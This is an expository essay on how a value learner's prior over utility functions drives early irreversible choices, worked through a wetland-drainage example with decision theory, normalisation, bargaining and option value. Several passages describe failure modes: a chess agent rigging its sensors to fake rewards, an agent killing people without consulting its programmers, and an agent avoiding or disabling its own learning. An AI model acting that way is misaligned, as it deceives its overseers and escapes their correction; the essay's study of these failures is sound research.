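# How a Value Learner's Prior over Utility Functions Shapes Its Early Irreversible Actions

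## What a value learner is and why its prior acts first

A value learner is an artificial agent that starts out unsure which goal it should pursue. Its designers give it a set of possible goals, with a probability for each, and it revises those probabilities as it observes the world, especially what people say and do. Daniel Dewey, an AI safety researcher, proposed the design in 2011. The hope is that such an agent could come to pursue what people value even though nobody managed to write that down in advance.

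The agent acts while it is still learning. At first it has no evidence, so its behaviour depends on the probabilities its designers chose. Many mistakes at this stage do little harm because the agent can reverse them once it has learned more, but others are permanent.

### A wetland and two utility functions

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. Suppose an agent manages a stretch of wetland for a rural district. It can drain the land for farming now or leave it as it is. Its designers have narrowed the possible goals to two utility functions: u1, which measures farm output, and u2, which measures the health of the wetland.

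| | If u1 is right (farm output) | If u2 is right (living wetland) |
|---|---|---|
| Drain now | +10 | −10 |
| Keep | 0 | 0 |

The designers give u1 a probability of p, which leaves 1 − p for u2. Those two numbers are the agent's prior, the probabilities it gives the candidate utility functions before it has any evidence. The agent has no doubts about the physical facts: draining produces fields, keeping leaves a marsh, and nobody can turn the fields back into the marsh. What it lacks is the knowledge of which column of the table applies. (That a 10 in one column is worth as much as a 10 in the other is an assumption too, and not an innocent one.)

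### Why leave the goal open

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes an early attempt to specify a utility function directly. In 2001, Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise happy faces and voices, then building an intelligent machine to produce as many of them as possible. The machine could best achieve that goal by filling the world with animatronic figures that mimic happiness, a flaw Hibbard later acknowledged. Soares argues that banning the figures would not fix the goal, because the machine would still maximise the same count by the closest permitted means.

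Another option is to have people give the agent rewards and let it maximise them. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, rejected this because such an agent's goal is the reward itself, rather than what people want from it. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess program that receives a reward of 1 for each win. If it were intelligent enough, the program would alter its sensors to always report a 1. A value learner instead treats the reward as evidence about its goal, and a faked reward is poor evidence. However, Everitt and Hutter also found that a carelessly designed value learner behaves just like a reward maximiser.

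### Dewey's agent

Dewey's agent works with two sets of probabilities, one over possible futures and one over what he called, in a passage that LessWrong's *Value Learning* page reproduces, "a pool of possible utility functions". Write h for the interaction history so far, meaning everything the agent has done and observed. Write h′ for a complete history that might grow out of h, and U for the pool. In simplified notation, the agent takes the action

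$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h, a) \sum_{u \in U} P(u \mid h')\, u(h')$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. u(h′) is the number that candidate u assigns to the complete history h′. P(u | h′) is the probability that u is the right candidate, given everything the agent would have seen by the end of that history. Multiplying the two and summing over the pool of candidates gives a score for the history. P(h′ | h, a) is the probability of that history if the agent takes action a now. Weighting each history's score by this probability and summing over all possible histories gives the score for the action.

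The outer sum resembles AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment it might be in and maximises expected reward. Dewey replaced AIXI's rewards with the inner sum. Theorists are still working out the consequences of assigning utilities to whole histories. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to a wider class of utility functions and must decide how to value a history when a hypothesis predicts only its beginning. Some researchers interpret this gap in the prediction as a chance that the agent dies.

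In the formula, the probability of u depends on the future history h′, not the present one. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows why this matters with an agent whose probabilities are split evenly between a utility function that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask its programmers which function is right. If it scores every future by its present even split, asking is worth 1 and causing the deaths at once is worth 1.5, so it kills three people without asking. If it scores each future by what it would have learned there, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. Armstrong considers the first scoring method an easy mistake to make without noticing.

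The formula leaves several parts unspecified. In a note on a closely related rule that uses possible worlds instead of histories, Dewey lists the hard ones: how to represent the pool of utility functions, what it means for one of them to be "correct", how to set the probability that it is, and how to add different utility functions together. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book about machine intelligence, also leaves for research the question of what kind of prior an AI should have, and over what kind of value functions.

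### From prior to posterior

When evidence arrives, the agent updates its prior by Bayes' rule. For a candidate u and a piece of evidence e,

$$P(u \mid e) = \frac{P(u)\, P(e \mid u)}{P(e)}$$

P(u) is the prior. P(e | u) is the likelihood, or how probable the evidence would be if u were the right candidate. The left side is the posterior. P(e) is the same for every candidate and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

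Suppose the people of the district vote to pay for restoring a marsh next door, and such a vote has a probability of 0.6 if u2 is right and 0.2 if u1 is. An agent that began with p = 0.9 now gives u1 a probability of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.06) = 0.75. An agent that began with p = 0.5 gives it 0.25. Both agents saw the same vote and applied the same rule, but the first still thinks the land should probably be used for farming.

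Dewey's proposal works only if designers tell the agent what counts as evidence about the utility function, including likelihoods such as the 0.6 and the 0.2. They could easily get this wrong, but that is a different failure from a bad prior, so from here on we assume that the likelihood is given and correct.

With enough votes the two agents come to agree. Concentration occurs when nearly all of the posterior probability lies on candidates that recommend the same actions. A third utility function that valued the wetland for its fishing would recommend keeping it, just as u2 does, so the agent would never need to tell those two apart. If each further vote is independent and as informative as the first, the agent that began at p = 0.5 has more than 96 percent of its probability on u2 after three votes, while the agent that began at p = 0.9 needs five to reach the same level. No number of votes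 can raise a candidate that began at zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior and anything times zero is zero. The agent can therefore learn only the candidates that start above zero, which make up its hypothesis class.

Votes can provide evidence before anyone touches the land. The agent that Everitt and Hutter describe learns from rewards instead. The likelihood of a reward is 1 if a candidate utility function assigns exactly that number to the current state, and 0 otherwise. Each reward therefore rules out the candidates that predicted a different number, and the rest keep the same odds relative to each other as in the prior. If this agent manages the wetland, u1 and u2 both predict a reward of 0 for as long as it keeps the land, so p stays where the designers set it. Draining the wetland would bring a reward of +10 or −10 and show which candidate is right, but the wetland would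 already be gone.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives an extreme example of the same problem, though it concerns AIXI and priors over environments, not over utility functions. For any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions that a program could carry out), a prior can put most of its probability on an environment that looks ordinary while AIXI follows the policy but gives a reward of 0 forever once AIXI departs from it. AIXI then has good reason never to depart. While it follows the policy, its observations fit this environment and the ordinary ones equally well, so the probability of the threat never falls. Nobody would choose this prior on purpose, and its importance for real systems is debatable, but it shows that a prior can fix an agent's behaviour permanently without any observation in its favour.

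Designers cannot avoid this by supplying no prior. Armstrong points out that an agent with no values at the start would have no motivation to do anything, including learn. He adds that if an agent learns on the job, its current values will strongly influence how it does the job.

### Irreversible actions and traps

An action is irreversible if it permanently rules out some outcomes. Irreversible actions aren't necessarily bad; vaccinating a child and publishing a book are both irreversible. A trap is a state with low value and no way out. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a very simple example: an agent earns 1 at every step as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it moves to a second state where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*,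 use "catastrophes" for errors that no later success can make up for, such as a car crash, and note that nearly all of learning theory assumes such errors don't occur.

Draining the wetland is irreversible whichever utility function is right, but whether the drained land is a trap depends on the utility function. It is the best state the agent can reach under u1 and the worst under u2. In Kosoy's example, the agent cannot tell beforehand which action leads to the bad state. The value learner, by contrast, can predict the result of draining the wetland in full detail. It is uncertain what that result is worth, and a better model of the physical world would not reduce that uncertainty.

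An agent that keeps the land can still drain it later, so if u1 turns out to be right, it loses only the harvests from the years in between. But if the agent drains the land and u2 turns out to be right, it may become certain of its error and have no way to correct it.

### The first decision and who pays for it

For any value of p, Dewey's formula determines what the agent does with the wetland when it has only p to go on. The formula averages over the two candidate utility functions, and the resulting decision can change if waiting would bring in evidence. Someone has to choose p before the agent starts, and for some values the agent will drain the wetland on its first day.

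If u2 was right, the agent records a loss of 10, but other people bear it, and environmental economists have long worried about who those people are. In *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998) treat the destruction of a unique natural asset, such as the Amazon, as a cost that one generation imposes on later ones, and they doubt that other goods could compensate for it. Preserving the asset is a kind of insurance, because later generations can still decide to use it. They allow that people in the future may value nature more than we do, or may live in a more synthetic world and be content with that, and their model includes explicit probabilities for a change in either direction. So the case for keeping the wetland cannot rest on a confident forecast that u2 is right.

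The designers who set p may never meet the people it affects. Soares writes that very small groups are likely to control the first advanced AI systems, and that it is unsettled whether the interests those systems serve should include those of children, animals and people not yet born. In the earlier wetland example, the vote was evidence from people who are alive now. The people with the most to lose from draining the wetland may not be born for decades, and until then they cannot vote, complain or answer a question. The agent can judge their interests only from indirect evidence and whatever its designers assumed when they picked p.

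## The weighted average of candidate utilities that drives the first action

Suppose the agent has to decide about the wetland today, with no vote coming and nobody to ask. Each candidate then keeps its prior probability in every future the agent considers, so P(u) can replace P(u | h′) in Dewey's formula. The score of an action a becomes

$$\sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h, a) \sum_{u \in U} P(u)\, u(h') = \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h, a)\, \bar{u}(h'), \quad \text{where } \bar{u}(h') = \sum_{u \in U} P(u)\, u(h')$$

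The function ū is the average of the candidate utility functions, weighted by their probabilities. Because expectation is linear, the agent gets the same expected utility whether it averages over the candidates first or over the futures first. An agent that is unsure of its goal and expects to learn nothing before acting therefore behaves exactly like an agent that is certain its goal is ū.

In the wetland example, keeping the land has an average utility of 0 and draining it has 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. At p = 0.6 the average for draining is +2, so the agent drains, even though it sees a 40 percent chance that this is the worst thing it could do. The decision changes at p = 0.5. Just above that point the agent drains the land as thoroughly as it would at p = 0.99, so its behaviour doesn't show how close the two averages were.

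The result also holds over many steps if the agent learns nothing about its goal along the way. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) consider a program that watches an expert and infers a probability distribution over the rewards the expert might be pursuing. For a fixed policy π and starting state s, the expected total reward is w(s, π) · R, where R lists the reward in each state and w lists how often the policy will visit each state, with later visits given less weight. This total is linear in R, so its expected value is w(s, π) · E[R], and the best policy under uncertainty is the best policy for the mean reward. The policies in this proof choose actions based only on the current state, so they cannot respond to new evidence about R.

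A designer might prefer the agent to use only the most probable candidate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, discuss two objections to the equivalent rule for moral theories: it ignores how much is at stake, and its result depends on how finely the theories are divided. If farm output has a probability of 0.4 and wetland health 0.6, an agent following the rule keeps the land. If wetland health is then split into two near-identical versions with 0.3 each, farm output becomes the most probable candidate and the agent drains the land, even though the weighted average is still −2.

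### Evidence that arrives after the action

The agent that Everitt and Hutter describe does learn something, but only from the reward that follows its action. Their Theorem 14 gives conditions under which this learning makes no difference to the choice of action. Write B(s | a) for the agent's probability that action a leads to state s, B(r | s) for its probability of then observing reward r, C(u) for the prior and C(u | s, r) for the posterior. The agent scores an action by

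$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} u(s)\, C(u \mid s, r)$$

The theorem covers actions after which the agent's forecast of the reward matches the forecast implied by its prior over utility functions. For these actions, the posterior averaged over all possible rewards equals the prior. The agent may expect to change its mind, but it cannot expect to change it in a particular direction. Summing over the rewards therefore leaves

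$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

which is the expected average utility again. An agent about to drain the wetland at p = 0.6 knows that the reward will tell it which candidate is right. It sees a 0.6 chance of finding out that it gained 10 and a 0.4 chance of finding out that it lost 10. The total is +2, just as it would be if no reward ever came.

The restriction on actions is meant to stop the agent from tampering with its evidence. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that can reach a neutral position or lose the game. The correct utility function, u1, gives these outcomes 0 and −1, and a mistaken one, u2, gives them 0 and +1. The prior is 2/3 for u1 and 1/3 for u2. Without the restriction, the program loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only u2 assigns that reward to a lost game, so all the probability moves to u2 and the program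 scores the plan at 1. With the restriction, the neutral position scores 0 and losing scores 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program avoids losing.

The restriction does not correct a bad prior. If the designers had swapped the two probabilities, losing would score +1/3, and the program would lose on purpose and leave its sensor intact.

Everitt and Hutter assume a single action followed by a single reward, and they leave longer sequences as an open question. They warn against one obvious extension, an agent that recalculates the average after each observation but judges its plans by the current average, which is the mistake in Armstrong's cake example. Suppose this agent could wait for the district's vote on the marsh next door. At p = 0.6, the chance of a vote for restoration is 0.36, and such a vote would lower p to 1/3 and stop the drainage. By the current average, draining now is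 worth 2 and waiting is worth only 0.64 × 2 = 1.28, so the agent has a reason to avoid learning the result. In the extreme case, it would modify itself so that it could no longer learn.

### Loudness

Multiplying a utility function by a positive constant leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. If the designers multiply u2 in the wetland table by ten, an agent certain of u2 would still make the same choice in every situation, including choices between gambles. But the multiplication changes the weighted average. At p = 0.6, draining now scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34, so the agent keeps the land.

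Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, show that the prior and the scale affect decisions only through their product. First they rescale every candidate to run from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. Let scale(u) be the distance between worst and best before this step. The loudness of a candidate is then

$$L(u) = \frac{P(u)\, \text{scale}(u)}{\sum_{u'} P(u')\, \text{scale}(u')}$$

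An agent that maximises the average of the original functions makes the same choices as one that maximises the average of the rescaled functions, with L in place of the prior. In the original table both scales are 10, so the loudness of u1 equals its prior, 0.6. After the designers multiply u2 by ten, the loudness of u1 is 6 / (6 + 40), or about 0.13. Lowering p to about 0.13 in the original table would have the same effect on the agent's choices.

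The equivalence holds for whole strategies, including those where the agent asks a person first and acts on the answer. An observer who saw only the agent's choices could not tell whether its designers thought u2 was probable or had just written it in large units.

One could object that a probability means something by itself, so designers should set the prior first and worry about units afterwards. Fallenstein and Stiennon accept that people have intuitions about probabilities, but they doubt that people have similar intuitions about units. The doubt is strongest when the agent is trying to learn what another agent wants. If Alice may prefer tea or may prefer coffee, nothing in her behaviour makes her preference under one hypothesis twice as strong as under the other. In that case p = 0.6 does not determine what happens to the wetland until someone chooses the units, and the choice may be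 fairly arbitrary. (A rule that guards against the worst plausible candidate has to compare units too.)

### Range, variance and moral theories

Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask how a person should act while unsure which moral theory is true. The most popular proposal is to weight the value each theory assigns to an action by the probability that the theory is true, which requires a common scale. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) consider someone unsure whether to accept total utilitarianism, which values the sum of wellbeing, or average utilitarianism, which values wellbeing per person. If the theories are scaled so that their stakes are equal in a world with one person, the total view determines almost every real choice about population, even for someone who thinks it improbable.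 Scaling them to match in a world of 10^100 people instead makes the average view determine almost all of these choices.

Normalisation is a rule for putting different utility functions on a common scale before averaging them. Range normalisation gives every function the same difference in utility between its best and worst options. Variance normalisation gives every function the same variance, which is the average squared distance of its options' utilities from their mean.

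Range normalisation gives more weight to candidates that sort nearly all options into two classes. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord imagine Sophie, who has 99 percent confidence in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 percent in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Under range normalisation, the lie is as bad on the strict theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she must tell the truth, even if her confidence in the strict theory is only 0.000001 percent. Variance normalisation scales down two-class theories, because having many options at each extreme gives them a large variance for their range. It gives relatively more weight to theories that treat most options as roughly equal and a few as extreme.

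The choice between the two rules can decide whether the agent drains the wetland. Suppose the agent scales each utility function using a hundred land-use plans that it considers equally likely. u2 gives 1 to the fifty plans that leave a living marsh and 0 to the rest. u1 gives 1 to a plan with a record harvest, 0 to one that ruins the soil, 0.45 to forty-nine others and 0.55 to the remaining forty-nine. Draining raises u1 from 0.45 to 0.55 and lowers u2 from 1 to 0. Both ranges are 1, so under range normalisation the agent drains only if p is above 0.91. The other rule divides by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which is 0.5 for u2 and about 0.086 for u1. Draining then produces a gain of 1.16 under u1 and a loss of 2 under u2, so the agent drains if p is above 0.63. Range normalisation gives the wetland more protection here only because u2, rather than u1, scores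 every plan either 0 or 1.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively prefer variance because they want equally probable theories to have equal influence on decisions. If a theory's influence is measured by its straight-line distance from a theory that is indifferent between all options, equal influence requires equal variance, although another measure of distance supports range. They also adapt the idea of voting power by measuring how much a small increase in a theory's probability improves decisions according to that theory, which again supports variance. But counting only how often the increase changes the decision supports equalising the average gap between pairs of options instead.

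It isn't obvious that theories should get an equal say. A utility function can't be treated unfairly the way a person can, and if a candidate implies that little is at stake, perhaps the agent should represent it that way. The three philosophers discuss this objection and disagree about whether equal say is relevant to how theories really compare. Stuart Armstrong, who worked with them on finding a principled rule, writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that in a certain sense the work failed.

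If a value learner normalises each candidate utility function over only the options in front of it, draining and keeping always end up one unit apart under both candidates. The agent then follows whichever candidate is more probable, and ignores whether the decision is unusually serious under one of them. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject this method, partly for that reason and partly because it can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. They would normalise across all the decisions an agent might face, weighted by how likely it was, before any evidence, to face them. They concede that this is hard to apply and offer it as a standard of correctness rather than a procedure, which makes it less helpful to someone building the agent. A designer who follows it also needs a second prior, over future decisions, and an error in that prior would change the value of draining just as an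 error in p would.

Options that nobody would choose can also change the scales. Return to the original wetland table and add a plan to pave over the marsh, which scores 0 under u1 and −50 under u2. Range normalisation now divides u1 by 10 and u2 by 50, so draining gains 1 under u1 and loses only 0.2 under u2. The agent now drains whenever p is above 1/6, rather than 1/2. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the scales using only options that no alternative matches or beats on every candidate. This excludes paving but does not solve the problem in general. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every normalisation that avoids such dominated choices, and does not always follow one candidate's ranking, will sometimes let an unchosen option change the result. Range normalisation also needs a finite range, so it cannot handle unbounded utility functions.

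### Bargaining instead of averaging

Bargaining theory offers a way to avoid common units. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat moral theories as if they were parties to a negotiation, and the same mathematics works for candidate utility functions. The agent chooses the option a that maximises

$$\prod_i \left(u_i(a) - d_i\right)^{p_i}$$

where pᵢ is the probability of candidate i and dᵢ is the utility it assigns to the disagreement point, the outcome if the parties fail to agree. If the designers multiply u2 and its disagreement value by ten, the product grows by the same factor for every option, so the choice stays the same.

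Suppose the agent can also drain only the upper meadow, which scores 7 under u1 and −3 under u2. At p = 0.6 the averages are:

| | Average with u2 as given | Average with u2 multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Drain everything | +2 | −34 |
| Drain the upper meadow | +3 | −7.8 |
| Keep | 0 | 0 |

An averaging agent drains the meadow in the first case and drains nothing in the second. Suppose the disagreement point is the worst score each candidate gives to any of the three options, which is 0 for u1 and −10 for u2. A bargaining agent then drains the upper meadow in both cases, and would do so for any p between 0.3 and 0.7.

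Bargaining gives less appealing results when no compromise is available. If the only options are to drain or keep the whole wetland, and the disagreement point stays where it is, the bargaining agent chooses a lottery. If it drains with probability q, the product is (10q)^p × (10(1 − q))^(1−p), which is largest at q = p. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove this for any two options on which two theories disagree. At p = 0.05, an averaging agent leaves the wetland alone, but a bargaining agent drains it with probability 0.05, which seems a poor way to be fair to u1 when the action is irreversible.

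The disagreement point also matters a great deal, and it is unclear what it should be because there is no real negotiation that could break down. Suppose the designers choose "leave the land alone", a natural default. Any drainage lowers u2 below its value at the default, and bargaining theory allows only agreements that leave no party worse off. The agent will then keep the wetland even if u2 has a probability of 1 percent. With bargaining, the designers no longer have to choose units, but their choice of default can outweigh almost any prior.

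Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that averaging, with a suitable normalisation, is better than bargaining. One reason is that bargaining gives different answers depending on how someone divides up a decision. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between two theories. Under one, the first choice matters much more than the second, and under the other, the reverse is true. If she bargains over the choices separately, she flips a coin for each. If she bargains over them together, she follows each theory on the choice that matters most under that theory. Averaging gives the same answer both ways, as long as the two choices are independent under both theories.

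Bargaining can also remove the incentive to learn. If the agent at p = 0.6 could wait for the district's vote before running its lottery, the chance of draining would fall to 1/3 after a vote for restoration and rise to 3/4 otherwise. The average chance would be 0.36 × 1/3 + 0.64 × 3/4 = 0.6, the same as before the vote. Neither candidate gains from the vote, so even a slight disadvantage to waiting would make the agent skip it. One possible repair is to calculate each candidate's expected share using the vote probabilities that would hold if that candidate were correct. Waiting then raises u1's expected share from 0.6 to about 0.67 and u2's from 0.4 to 0.5, so both gain.

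## When a Bayesian learner waits before an irreversible step

An agent that averages often has a reason to wait for the district's vote, though one that bargains over the wetland may not. At p = 0.6, an agent that follows Dewey's formula will drain after the vote only if the district rejects restoration. Rejection has a probability of 0.64 and would raise p to 0.75, making draining worth 5. Waiting is therefore worth 0.64 × 5 = 3.2, compared with 2 for draining today, so the agent waits even without a rule about being careful with wetlands.

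This calculation leaves out any utility lost by waiting. If there is such a loss, the agent drains the land immediately when p exceeds some threshold, even if conclusive evidence is coming.

### Two periods and one irreversible choice

Economists studied this kind of waiting long before anyone proposed value learners. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked when to develop wild land if people will later learn more about its value. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their expected values make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

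Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version of the model. A planner can develop a piece of land now (1) or leave it alone (0), and development is permanent. B₁ is the benefit in the first period. B₂ is the benefit in the second period, which depends on an unknown θ that the planner learns just before that period begins. The two choices are worth

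$$V(1) = B_1(1) + E[B_2(1, \theta)]$$

$$V(0) = B_1(0) + E[\max\{B_2(0, \theta),\, B_2(1, \theta)\}]$$

In the second line the maximum is inside the expectation, because a planner who left the land alone can look at θ before choosing again. A planner who ignored the coming information would put the maximum outside and undervalue leaving the land. Quasi-option value is the size of this error:

$$QOV = E[\max\{B_2(0, \theta),\, B_2(1, \theta)\}] - \max\{E[B_2(0, \theta)],\, E[B_2(1, \theta)]\}$$

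Quasi-option value is never negative, since choosing after seeing θ is at least as good as choosing before. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher concedes that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including Fisher, simply used the expected values.

For a value learner, θ is the identity of the right utility function. Suppose the agent will learn it for certain after one period, and let the +10 or −10 stand for the whole future value of draining, counted from the day the agent drains. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent counts a result that comes one period later at 90 percent of its value. If it waits, it will drain only if u1 turns out to be right, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10p = 9p. Draining now is worth 20p − 10. The agent drains at once when

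$$20p - 10 > 9p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{10}{11} \approx 0.91$$

With no prospect of new information, the learner would have drained at any p above 0.5. At p = 0.6, waiting is worth 5.4 with the information and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 without it, so the quasi-option value is 3.6.

The agent may drain the wetland immediately even when quasi-option value is positive. At p = 0.95, quasi-option value is 0.45, but the agent values draining now at 9 and loses 0.9 by delaying, so it drains. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes quasi-option value from the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investments. Quasi-option value measures the value of learning if the land is preserved, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures the net gain from preserving it. In the wetland at p = 0.6, that net gain is 5.4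 − 2 = 3.4, slightly less than the quasi-option value of 3.6. Fisher had called the two concepts equivalent, but the derivation assumes that the planner would delay even without learning, and at p = 0.6 the agent would not.

### Weaker evidence and heavier discounting

Few agents can expect to learn the right utility function for certain in one period. If the agent can expect only the district's vote, waiting is worth 0.9 × (12p − 4) over the range where the vote could change its decision. The agent then drains at once if p is above about 0.70. Two independent votes raise the threshold to 0.76. If a new vote came every period, the threshold would lie between 0.70 and 0.91, because the agent could wait again after the first result but could never do better than learning everything at once.

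Whether the agent waits depends on its discount factor, δ, as well as on the evidence. With full learning, it drains when p > 1/(2 − δ).

| Discount factor | Threshold with full learning | Threshold with one vote | Threshold with no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

An agent gains nothing by waiting for evidence too weak to change its decision, even if it doesn't discount the future at all. At p = 0.8, a vote for restoration would only lower p to 0.57, and the agent would still drain.

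The scale of the utility functions also matters here. With full learning and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent drains when the odds p/(1 − p) exceed the size of the loss under u2. If the designers had multiplied u2 by ten, the loss would be 100 instead of 10, and the threshold for p would rise from 10/11 to 100/101.

All these thresholds depend on the agent's own estimate of what it might learn, and it makes that estimate with its prior. For any p above 0.5, the quasi-option value with full learning is 9(1 − p), and the cost of delay is 2p − 1. Suppose the designers set p to 0.99 when the evidence available to them justified only 0.6. The agent then values the information at 0.09 and the delay at 0.98, so it drains. At p = 0.6 it would have valued the information at 3.6 and the delay at 0.2. The overconfident agent makes no mistake in its calculation, and it could tell its designers exactly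 why waiting isn't worthwhile. A prior that is wrong about the wetland is also wrong about how much the agent could learn about the wetland. (A candidate that the designers left out of the list adds nothing to the value of waiting, even if it is the right one.)

Waiting therefore protects against a bad prior only if the prior is not too confident, so it helps least when the designers' error is largest.

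### When better information speeds up an irreversible choice

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that for all-or-nothing choices, such as draining the whole wetland, the prospect of better information never makes an agent less willing to wait. The value of draining now does not depend on what evidence is coming, since the agent will have nothing left to decide, while the value of waiting can only rise as the evidence improves. An agent that would wait for one vote would therefore also wait for two.

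When the first-period choice is a matter of degree, better information can raise or lower it. Let x be that choice, such as the amount of land the agent leaves intact, let π be the agent's probabilities after the evidence arrives, and let J(x, π) be the best expected utility it can still achieve. Epstein looks at the slope of J in x, which measures how much a little more x now will help later. If this slope is a convex function of π, better information leads the agent to choose a higher x, and if it is concave, a lower x. If it is neither, better information can move x in either direction.

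For a planner who can pave farmland for highways a little at a time, the slope is convex in π, so the planner paves less when better information is coming. But Epstein also considers a person who divides their wealth between three periods and learns something about the return on savings before the second. Consumption is irreversible because the person can't save what they have already consumed. Whether they consume less while waiting depends on their relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it is below 1, better information makes them save more. At 1 it has no effect, and above 1 they consume more in the first period because they expect to invest more wisely later and can worry less about the future.

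Expecting better information can also raise or lower the number of machines a factory owner orders, if the owner must order them before learning about prices but can hire workers afterwards. The owner orders fewer machines if machines and workers replace each other easily, and may order more if they don't.

How much these exceptions matter is debatable. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need modification when development can be partial. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the general tendency to wait. They show that two conditions other economists had thought necessary for it are only sufficient, and argue that the factory is not an exception under a better definition of flexibility. They consider the remaining exceptions special and probably unimportant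 in practice. However, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, an abstract on the same question, reports that the tendency fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, which is consistent with the case of Epstein's savers.

The wetland is an all-or-nothing choice, so Epstein's simplest result covers it. An agent that gradually uses up a stock of timber is more like the savers. If its candidate utility functions have steeply diminishing returns, it could burn more timber now because it expects to learn what the timber is good for.

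### Thinking about values before acting

So far the evidence has come from outside the agent, but the agent might also learn by examining its options and values more closely. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove that under certain conditions this kind of examination always has a positive expected value. Their example is an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. At first each sees only a choice between sharing the fruit and fighting over it. When they think about what sharing could mean, they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they want.

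In the theorem, an agent splits its best option A into two finer versions. It doesn't yet know their utilities, u₁ and u₂ (here two numbers, not the wetland's candidates), or the probability q that choosing A would have meant the first version. The theorem assumes that the agent's present valuation of A equals the valuation it expects after reflection, U(A) = E[q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂]. It also assumes that the agent sees some chance that the two versions differ in value, and that reflection costs nothing. The larger of two different numbers is always greater than a weighted average of them, so

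$$E[\max\{u_1, u_2\}] > E[q u_1 + (1 - q) u_2] = U(A)$$

An agent that commits to A accepts the average, whereas an agent that reflects first can pick the better version.

When each round of reflection lowers the agent's utility by a fixed amount and brings a smaller expected gain than the one before, the agent should continue until the next expected gain is below that amount. If even the first gain is too small, it should not reflect at all. Suppose the agent could drain the wetland with open ditches or buried pipes. It expects one method to be worth 1 more than its current estimate for draining and the other 1 less, but it doesn't know which is better. A study lasting one period would tell it. At p = 0.6 the study is worthwhile, since draining after it is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and draining now is worth 2. At p = 0.99 the agent is more confident and again has no reason to wait, since 0.9 ×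 10.8 = 9.72 is less than 9.8.

London and Mohseni conclude that a rational agent should refine its values first and maximise afterwards. The theorem supports this only from the agent's own point of view. Its first assumption rules out an agent that expects reflection to lower its estimate of A, but an agent with a badly wrong prior can still satisfy it. A result about conflicts between values is more promising for the wetland. If the agent considers it possible that some version of an option is better than every alternative on both values, reflection has a positive probability of finding one, though the theorem gives no estimate of that probability. For example, the agent might discover a crop that grows in standing water, and then it would not need to compare the units of u1 and u2.

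### Caution near a state with no return

Ordinary planning can also make an agent cautious, even when it doesn't expect to learn anything. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studied a planner that moves along a line of states with an inescapable catastrophe at the bottom. The planner maximises expected discounted reward and has no built-in dislike of risk. In one setting, a safe action always moves it up by 1, and a risky action moves it up by 24 with probability 0.65 and down by 30 otherwise. The risky action moves it up by 5.1 on average, but the best plan is to play safe in the 30 states closest to the catastrophe, where a single loss would land it there.

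The pattern reverses when the planner's position is getting worse whatever it does. In another setting, the safe action moves it down by 16, while the risky one moves it up by 30 with probability 0.4 and down by 50 otherwise. The risky action is worse on average, but the planner takes it when close to the catastrophe because the safe action would only delay the catastrophe slightly. Chen found this in all 69 declining settings tested.

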